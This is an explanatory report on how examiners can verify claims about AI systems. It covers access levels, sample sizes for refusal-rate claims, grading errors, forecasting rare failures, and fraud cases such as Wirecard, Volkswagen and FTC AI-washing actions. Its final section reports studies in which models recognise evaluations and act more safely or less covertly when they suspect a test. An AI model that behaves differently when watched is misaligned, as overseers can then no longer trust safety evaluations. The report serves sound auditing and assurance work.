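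With gray-box access, the examiner can see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose the model has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a harmful answer to a particular request. An examiner who sent the request 100 times would have an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing only refusals. An examiner who could see the probabilities might notice the problem on the first attempt. Some forms of gray-box access also let the examiner *fine-tune* the model (train it further on chosen examples), which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

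With white-box access, the examiner can use the model's internal workings to calculate more effective attacks. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An examiner with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity reveals if the user is conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the examiner has much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

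White-box access improves the evidence that a failure or an ability is absent, but it does not prove it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models, including ones written by people, are about as effective as white-box attacks. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code and internal test results. An examiner who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on the gaps.

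Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as gray-box. An examiner's report should therefore list what the examiner could actually do.

### Access in practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box access with minimal information, gray-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels describe only what an examiner receives, so they are not equivalent to the AI Assurance Levels. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide gray-box access. Companies have already provided parts of it, such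 as fine-tuning and word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of how their filters work. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving outside evaluators in the autumn could change this.

Time is often a tighter limit than access, and extra documents help little if evaluators can't read them before the deadline. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

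### The developer's case for restricting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving examiners access. An attacker could use an examiner's notes on how to get past the filters. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. An examiner who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though this covers all third parties, not just reviewers. Supervising examiners also takes staff time and can delay a release.

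Several arrangements reduce these risks:

- *Remote access without copying*: The examiner runs white-box tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. In one version, the examiner develops the tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one.
- *Secure rooms*: The examiner works on the developer's premises with monitored equipment. Casper and colleagues compare this to the inspection of nuclear facilities.
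- *Limited accounts*: Each examiner can open only the material needed for a particular task, the system records what they open, and the account expires automatically.
- *Separate teams*: Different examiners see different parts of the company's work, so no one person has the full picture.
- *Contracts*: Examiners accept confidentiality duties and liability for leaks.

These arrangements answer most of the security objection, particularly when examiners work on site. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. Remote access is less mature. Some combinations of internal data would let an examiner reconstruct the model, so the developer needs a way to challenge individual requests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried hardware that keeps the model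 secret from the examiner and the tests secret from the developer. They say it has been tried only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The demand on staff time is harder to avoid, although a single contact person and standard terms would help. Black-box access may be a reasonable compromise for a small developer or a minor model update, but it is harder to justify for a claim that a leading model lacks a dangerous ability.

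### When a developer refuses evidence or supplies it late

Missing evidence matters if it could change the conclusion. When documents are missing from a sample, the PCAOB has auditors consider what would follow if all the missing items were wrong. Suppose an examiner selects 1,000 results from the developer's tests and finds four harmful answers, but the developer cannot produce some of the other results. If three are missing, the worst case is seven failures, or 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit before allowing for sampling error. If 20 are missing, the worst case is 2.4%, and the examiner needs other evidence. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard instructed auditors testing controls to ordinarily count any item they could not test as a lapse.

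An examiner can sometimes replace the missing evidence, for example by sending more requests if the developer will not allow direct study of the filters. A written representation is a poor substitute for strong evidence because it is the weakest kind. If the developer withholds the log of filter changes, the examiner may have no basis for relying on the developer's controls. Control risk then returns to 100%, and the acceptable detection risk in the running example falls from 10% to 5%. If the examiner cannot test enough to reach 5%, they cannot give reasonable assurance.

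The reason for a refusal also matters. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether missing items suggest fraud or cast doubt on management's integrity. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration for disputes. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could benefit from hiding bad results. Some refusals are legitimate, since privacy law or export controls may prevent a developer from sharing certain material. These refusals are not grounds for suspicion, but they still leave the examiner without the evidence.

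When evidence arrives too late to test, the examiner should either postpone the report or treat the evidence as missing. For example, a developer might hand over 50,000 log entries two days before the report is due. The parties can make late delivery less likely by agreeing in advance on what the developer will provide and when. The European Commission's rules require a platform to describe its controls before the auditor begins any procedures, and to give any further access without undue delay. The two sides also sign an agreement with a timetable and a way to resolve disputes, which the auditor attaches to the report. Auditors who still cannot reach reasonable assurance have to explain why.

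If the evidence remains inadequate, the examiner can either decline to give an opinion or agree with the developer on a narrower claim. Narrowing the claim is acceptable only if they state in the report what they removed and why. Otherwise, a developer could keep any awkward subject out of the report by withholding the evidence about it.

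## Deciding how many tests are enough

An examiner who has chosen an acceptable detection risk can find the number of test requests needed with a short calculation. The calculation assumes that the requests are a random sample and that the scoring is always correct. Both assumptions are hard to meet when testing a language model, and detecting very low failure rates takes an impractical number of requests.

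### The formula for a clean run

Suppose the assistant complies with exactly 1% of the harmful requests in the defined set, so the claim of "under 1%" is just false. Each random request then has a 99% chance of passing, and the chance that *n* requests all pass is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 requests this is still 37%, so 100 clean results are weak evidence for the claim. The examiner should continue until the chance falls to the accepted risk of missing a failure rate this high, α. If *p* is the tolerable failure rate:

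(1 − p)ⁿ = α

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 1% and α = 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so the examiner needs 299 clean results. For α = 10%, 230 are enough. An assistant that is well over the limit is less likely to pass; with a true failure rate of 2%, it would have a 0.2% chance of passing all 299 tests.

In the running example, the acceptable detection risk was 10% if the developer's controls caught half of all material errors, and 5% if the examiner could not rely on them. The examiner therefore needs 69 more requests if the controls are poor. If other procedures also caught half of the false claims, the request tests could have a 20% risk of missing one, and the examiner would need only 161 requests. These differences are trivial if software scores the answers, but they matter if a specialist has to read each one.

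The rule of three is a convenient shortcut. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the examiner needs about 3/p clean results at 5% risk. Conversely, *n* clean results support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. At 10% risk, the 3 becomes 2.3.

The formula does not include the number of requests the assistant receives. The PCAOB likewise notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. An examiner needs 299 clean results whether the assistant receives a million requests or a billion. At the same failure rate, however, a billion requests would produce a thousand times as many failures.

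### How auditors use the same calculation

Financial auditors call this method attribute sampling. They draw items at random and check each for a yes-or-no property, such as whether someone approved an invoice. The UK version of the international standard on audit sampling, *ISA (UK) 530* (Financial Reporting Council, 2025), defines sampling risk as the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking everything would. The standard requires a sample large enough to make this risk acceptably low, but it does not set a number.

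American guidance is more specific. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate lapses in 5% of cases tests 60 items and finds no lapses, and may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. The formula puts this risk at 4.6%. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), which covers audits of US federal agencies, gives a sample of 45 for the same tolerable rate at 90% confidence, as does the formula.

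Auditors can use samples this small because they can tolerate a fairly high rate of lapses and have other evidence. GAO/CIGIE explain that 90% confidence is generally enough for controls because auditors also interview staff, watch them work and test the accounts directly. An AI examiner who copied the sample size without considering the reasons for it would get a weak result. If an assistant complies with none of 60 harmful requests, that supports a claim that it complies with under 5% of such requests, but not that it complies with under 1%.

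### What one failure changes

If the sample contains one failure, the examiner has to allow for the chance that an assistant at the limit would produce either one failure or none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

For a 1% limit and 5% risk, allowing one failure requires at least 473 tests, 58% more than the 299 required when no failures are allowed. Allowing two failures raises the minimum to 628.

| Tolerable failure rate | No failures, 10% risk | No failures, 5% risk | One failure, 5% risk |
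| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.001% | 230,258 | 299,572 | about 474,400 |

The observed rate can be well below the limit without supporting the claim. In the earlier example of 1,000 results from the developer's own tests, the examiner found four harmful answers and could not obtain three other results. An assistant at the 1% limit would have about a 3% chance of producing four failures or fewer, so four failures in a complete set would support the claim at 5% risk. If the three missing results were also failures, the total would be seven. An assistant at the limit would have about a 22% chance of producing seven failures or fewer, which is above the 5% allowed.

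Running another 174 tests after finding one failure in 299, and treating the result as an ordinary sample of 473, raises the risk of passing an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. The assistant can pass with no failures in the first 299 tests, or with one failure in those tests and none in the next 174. GAO/CIGIE tell auditors not to use the standard tables for a sample they have extended like this, and generally to consult a sampling specialist before extending one. The simplest solution is to decide before testing how many failures to allow.

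The FRC lets auditors treat a lapse as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the rest of the population. This is a sensible rule for AI too. A developer who wants to dismiss a failure as a fluke can find something unusual about almost any harmful answer, such as a strange phrase in the request, but other unusual requests may also produce harmful answers.

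A test that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. Even an assistant with a rate of 0.1% would be rejected about a quarter of the time. The PCAOB regards wrongly rejecting a sound set of accounts as mainly an efficiency problem, because further work would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right answer. An AI examiner may not have the time or budget for that work. To give the 0.5% assistant a 90% chance of passing while keeping the 5% risk, the examiner would need about 2,550 requests and could allow up to 17 failures.

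### Related prompts

The formula treats each request as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, testers often write a few attack templates and fill in different topics. A template that gets past the filters for one topic will probably work for others, so the tenth request from a template adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

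Here *m* is the number of prompts from each template, and ρ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means all the prompts from a template pass or fail together. With 300 prompts from 30 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. If all 300 pass, the examiner can support a claim that the failure rate is under about 5.4%, not 1%. An assistant with a failure rate of 1% would have roughly a 58% chance of passing all 300.

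Writing more variations of the same 30 templates barely helps, because at this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 60, however many prompts the examiner writes. To match 300 independent prompts, the examiner would need 1,650 prompts from 165 templates, or about 300 templates used once each.

The adjustment is approximate because it is normally used to correct averages, not runs without failures. An examiner also can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, since there are no failures to compare. The estimate would have to come from tests on another model or an earlier version. Without such data, it is safest to count templates instead of prompts.

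### Tests that do not resemble use

A random sample supports a conclusion only about the set it came from. The refusal claim therefore covers only "requests drawn from the defined set", but readers will want to know how the assistant behaves in ordinary use. Suppose 10% of real harmful requests are in languages that the set leaves out, and the assistant complies with 15% of those and 0.1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 1.6%, yet it has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests drawn from the set.

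Sampling real conversations would help, if privacy rules allow it, but the examiner has to check which conversations the developer saved. A developer may save only the requests that its filters flagged. The sample would then leave out the attacks the filters missed, which are the ones the examiner most needs to find.

The examiner can also divide the requests into groups and sample each one separately, which auditors call stratification. The FRC notes that results from one group can be projected only to that group. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of ten topics, the examiner would need 299 clean results per topic, or 2,990 in total. Stratification requires many more tests, but it lets the parties set stricter limits for the most dangerous topics, where frequent failures could go unnoticed under a single overall limit.

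### Mistakes in scoring

A larger sample does not correct errors by the people or software that decide whether an answer is harmful. Auditors call this kind of problem *non-sampling risk*, and the PCAOB notes that an auditor can check every item and still miss a misstatement.

If graders recognise only 80% of harmful answers, an assistant that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail 0.8% of the time, and the examiner needs 373 clean results instead of 299 for the same confidence. If graders wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless answers, even a perfect assistant has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a flag. A second grader can recheck the flagged answers quickly because there are few of them. Finding the harmful answers that graders missed is harder because they could be anywhere among the answers that passed.

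An examiner can measure how many harmful answers graders miss by mixing known harmful answers into the graders' work. By the same formula, if a grader catches all of 59 planted answers chosen at random from a collection, the examiner can conclude at 5% risk that the grader would miss under 5% of such answers. The planted answers need to be as subtle as those the assistant might actually give. A language model used as a grader may also have a blind spot, for example for instructions disguised as computer code, in which case no number of test requests would reveal failures of that kind.

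For the refusal claim, a reasonable plan at 10% risk would allow two failures in 531 requests. If the graders catch only about 90% of harmful answers, the plan would need roughly 590 requests. The examiner would use a different template for each request and, because the claim covers all of July through September, send about 45 a week over that period.

### The accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies

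Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general over how it had advertised the software's accuracy. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes the state's allegation that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that the figures were false or what the true error rate was.

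According to Fierce Healthcare, the company's advertising put "critical" hallucinations, or statements made up by an AI system, below 0.001% and "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000. Both figures are the same rate, so a hospital would need definitions to know how "critical" and "severe" errors differ. It would also need to know what the company was counting, such as sentences or summaries. One error per 100,000 summaries is a stricter limit than one per 100,000 sentences, which would allow 20 errors per 100,000 summaries if each summary had 20 sentences.

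If the figure refers to summaries, an examiner would need about 300,000 correctly judged summaries with no severe errors to support it at 5% risk. One severe error would raise the number to about 474,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough, but checking them would be difficult. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers missed half of the severe errors, the examiner would need about 600,000 summaries.

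Software could do a first check, but it would have to be extremely accurate. At the advertised limit, 300,000 summaries would contain about three severe errors, and software that missed them would make the product look free of severe errors. Even if the product met that limit, 5.4 million summaries could contain about 54 severe errors, which could matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

### Average users and attackers

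A failure rate describes what happens when someone picks requests at random, but attackers look for requests that work. Suppose a set contains 10,000 requests, of which 100 always cause a failure and the rest never do. The failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the 100 can use it every time and share it with others. The earlier figure of a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts applies when each attempt is independent. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

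For a claim about attackers, the effort needed to find a failure is often more informative than a failure rate. An examiner might report that four specialists worked for 200 hours and found no way past the filters. The rule of three does not turn this result into a probability, because the specialists' attempts are not a random sample of what attackers might try. A more skilled team might succeed on the first day. The refusal claim therefore needs both random requests and attacks by specialists, with separate results for each.

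### Failures too rare to test for

Some claims concern failures so serious that even one would be too many. To be 95% confident that a system has at least a 95% chance of getting through its next *N* uses without a failure, an examiner needs about 58*N* tests with no failures (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4). A system that will be used a million times would therefore need about 58 million tests.

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and other life-critical systems, which have historically needed failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of under 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted their best-known paper on the subject. By the rule of three, an examiner would need 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) without a failure to support a claim that a system meets such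 a requirement. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability was often higher than anyone could demonstrate, even where engineers might have achieved it. They showed that if an examiner has no prior reason for confidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. They concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such as models of the system's structure and good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to demonstrate the required reliability.

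An examiner can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards to reduce the number of tests needed, but only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. If both filters learned from similar data, though, they may miss the same unusual requests. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure directly, the examiner would have to test the filters together, which again takes about 3 million clean results.

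According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The limit is somewhat less severe for language models, because automated requests are cheap and can run in parallel. At one cent each, including scoring, 3 million requests would cost $30,000. The requests would still have to be varied and representative, and the grader would have to recognise a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

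### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have tried to learn about rare failures from fewer tests by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Because a model's answers vary, a request that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate this chance for a single request. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model, sample its answers, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers, the original's rate is about 0.01%. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.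 It requires an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original, and it does not identify which other requests are a concern.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, address the second problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each request's chance of producing a harmful answer in a small test set, then use the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. The prediction relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. If *p* is the riskiest request's chance of producing a harmful answer, −ln(*p*) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

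Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If *p* is the riskiest request's chance, −ln(*p*) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln(*p*) by the same factor, it falls to 3.89 at 100,000 requests. An examiner who has seen no harmful answers could therefore predict that the riskiest of 100,000 requests has about a 2% chance of producing one.

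To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's word probabilities. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were this close, and 34% were too low. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers and looked for key information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

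This accuracy is useful for deciding where to test further, but not for concluding that a rate is below a fixed limit. A forecast of 0.3% that could be wrong by a factor of ten does not show that the rate is below 1%. The method also gives no margin of error that an examiner could use as α, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They assumed that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their largest comparisons covered about three orders of magnitude, so forecasts for billions of requests remain extrapolation.

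Later work suggests that the forecasts can be much too optimistic on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic in a public data set, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the true risk of the worst prompts. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

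Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the small test set. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion uses would include about 100. A forecast based only on common prompts cannot work if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind. Jones and colleagues generated each set of requests from a single instruction, which may have made the requests less varied than those in real use and the forecasts easier.

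*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by searching for extreme cases and then estimating how often ordinary prompts would produce them. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models for answers that consume excessive computing resources. The method would be harder to apply to the refusal claim, because resource use is easy to measure but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgment.

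Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts of its behavior become more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. A developer could use such training to make a system more predictable for an examiner, but the examiner would need to check the forecasts on kinds of prompts not used in the training.

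## Allowing for fraud and deception

Sample size calculations assume that nobody is trying to influence the result. An examiner who checks more of a developer's test records is more likely to find an accidental error, because the error stays where it is. But a person committing fraud can learn which records the examiner plans to check and make those records look right. A model that recognises a test can cause a similar problem even if everyone at the developer is honest.

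### Why auditors treat fraud separately from error

Fraud differs from error in intent. An engineer who accidentally leaves 200 failures out of the results for the refusal claim has made an error, but leaving them out to get below the 1% limit is fraud, even though the reported rate is the same. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act in which managers, employees or outsiders use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Auditors are concerned with whether the deception caused a material misstatement, and do not decide whether anyone broke the law.

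The standard covers audits of financial statements, but most of its reasoning also applies to claims about AI. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and PCAOB's *AS 2401* gives several reasons:

- *Concealment*: People who commit fraud withhold evidence, answer questions falsely or forge documents. Auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic, and the PCAOB does not expect them to be experts at it.
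- *Collusion*: Several employees can give the same false explanation, or an outside company can confirm something untrue. An auditor who has done everything properly may then find false evidence persuasive.
- *Management override*: Managers can alter records, order staff to do so, or bypass controls that otherwise seem to work. The IAASB therefore considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees.

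Collusion also makes combining several procedures less useful. Suppose three engineers each have an independent 50% chance of mentioning that someone dropped failures from the results. An examiner who interviews all three has a 12.5% chance of hearing nothing about it (0.5³). If a manager has agreed on a story with all three, that chance may be close to 100%.

According to the PCAOB, people who commit fraud generally have an incentive, an opportunity and a way to justify it to themselves. All three are easy to imagine for the refusal claim. A developer just above the 1% limit could lose a contract, its own staff score the answers, and they may tell themselves that next month's filter will fix the problem anyway.

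### What an auditor has to do about fraud

Auditors must provide the same reasonable assurance about fraud as about error. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, but the IAASB does not let auditors use this to justify accepting weak evidence.

The PCAOB requires auditors to be sceptical. They must not assume that managers are either honest or dishonest, whatever their own past experience with the company. They must also follow up inconsistent answers and documents that may not be genuine, and must not design their work to favour evidence that supports the company's claims.

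External auditors must ask managers, directors and internal auditors whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged fraud, and obtain written representations about it. A dishonest manager can lie, but asking gives honest employees a chance to report what they know.

Some of the work has to be unpredictable. Auditors may count cash or stock without warning. An AI examiner could send requests on dates the developer does not know in advance, or ask for the filter log from a week the developer did not expect to be asked about.

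Auditors also commonly respond to the risk of fraud by seeking confirmation from outside the company. The PCAOB suggests asking customers to confirm the terms of their contracts and the absence of side agreements, and sometimes speaking to them as well as writing. An examiner checking claims about an AI assistant could ask customers which version they received.

The IAASB also requires auditors to test for management override in every audit, however trustworthy the managers seem. Auditors examine manual entries and adjustments in the accounts, including those made at the end of the period. For the refusal claim, the closest equivalent would be to examine manual changes to the scores, especially those made in the last days of September.

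If auditors find fraud, they have to reconsider the evidence they already have. A developer that deliberately altered one test result may have altered others, and auditors can no longer take its managers' written representations at face value. In exceptional cases, auditors may have to withdraw.

The IAASB (2025) revised its standard in July 2025 in response to public concern about the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The new version and its British counterpart, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, apply to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The IAASB's version requires auditors to find out how a company handles allegations from whistleblowers. When an auditor's report describes the most significant matters in the audit, the headings must make clear which ones concern fraud. Readers of AI reports would benefit from the same rule, because a suspicion is easy to hide in a general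 section on "limitations".

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that documents about the accounts were false.

The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Much of the money had supposedly been at a bank in Singapore before it was moved to the Philippines. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank for account information, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said that the fraud was elaborate and involved parties around the world. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking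 on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

The bank knew first-hand whether it held the money, so its confirmation would have been stronger evidence than the trustee's documents, even though the trustee was also outside Wirecard. Confirmation is most valuable when it comes directly from whoever has first-hand knowledge, through a channel the audited company doesn't control. An AI examiner who wants to know how much computing power a developer used should therefore contact the cloud provider independently, rather than accept a statement that the developer forwards. The provider could still be colluding with the developer, but a fraud that needs the help of a large outside company is harder to arrange.

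### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised official emissions tests. Its diesel cars ran their full pollution controls during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

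Laboratory tests had missed the problem for years when researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road even though they had passed in the laboratory. Testing just three cars in normal driving revealed a discrepancy that more laboratory tests would have missed. The measurements did not prove intent, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted using the software.

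### Known misstatements about AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought a series of cases over false claims about AI. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (DLA Piper, 2026) counts 13 from the start of 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses, so a buyer's professional experience is not much protection against false claims.

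Workado, for example, advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53%, and that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing. That August the FTC approved a final order barring Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The agency alleged that the 98% figure was false, misleading or unsupported, which could result from carelessness as well as fraud. An examiner could have distinguished 98% accuracy from 53% by testing the tool on about 20 varied texts.

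Other claims need evidence about how a product works. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold a service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the settlement became final in August 2026, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). PPC Land reports that the firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

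US prosecutors made a similar allegation about Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases automatically. In 2025 they charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Morris (2025) reports in Fortune that, according to the Justice Department, the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of overseas contractors completed the purchases. Dynamis LLP's *AI-Powered Fraud and DOJ's Expanding Enforcement Toolkit* summarises allegations that Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors by claiming the app was automated. An investor who tested the app by buying shoes would have received them without learning whether software or a person had placed the order. The company had an internal dashboard that tracked automation, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret (Payment Expert, 2025).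 An examiner would have had reason to insist on seeing the dashboard.

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 model in April 2025 was less clear-cut. LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and changed its own rules. The public version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". Whether or not anyone meant to mislead, many readers applied the experimental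 version's accurate score to the public version.

These cases are a poor guide to how common misstatements are, because regulators choose which cases to pursue and skilful deception may never be discovered. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their abilities. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

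### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so people at the company knew about it. Training could produce similar behaviour in a language model without anyone intending it. The developer's managers would sign written representations that were sincere but false, and interviews would reveal no inconsistencies. This would not be fraud under the IAASB's definition, which covers only acts by people.

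Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and does not imply that the model is conscious. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They then scored how strongly the model's answers pointed to a test. In a random pair of one test transcript and one real transcript, the test transcript would score higher 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of proprietary models, the newest model did best.

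A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, provided the models answered honestly. In one part of the study, the models also mislabelled roughly 40% to 60% of real coding transcripts as tests, depending on which family of models had written the transcripts. A model that makes this mistake so often might behave as carefully in real use as in tests.

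Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks involving simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But this is only a correlation, and the tasks that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse, and then went ahead anyway.

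Experiments that change a model's recognition that it is being tested provide stronger evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model took more covert actions when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

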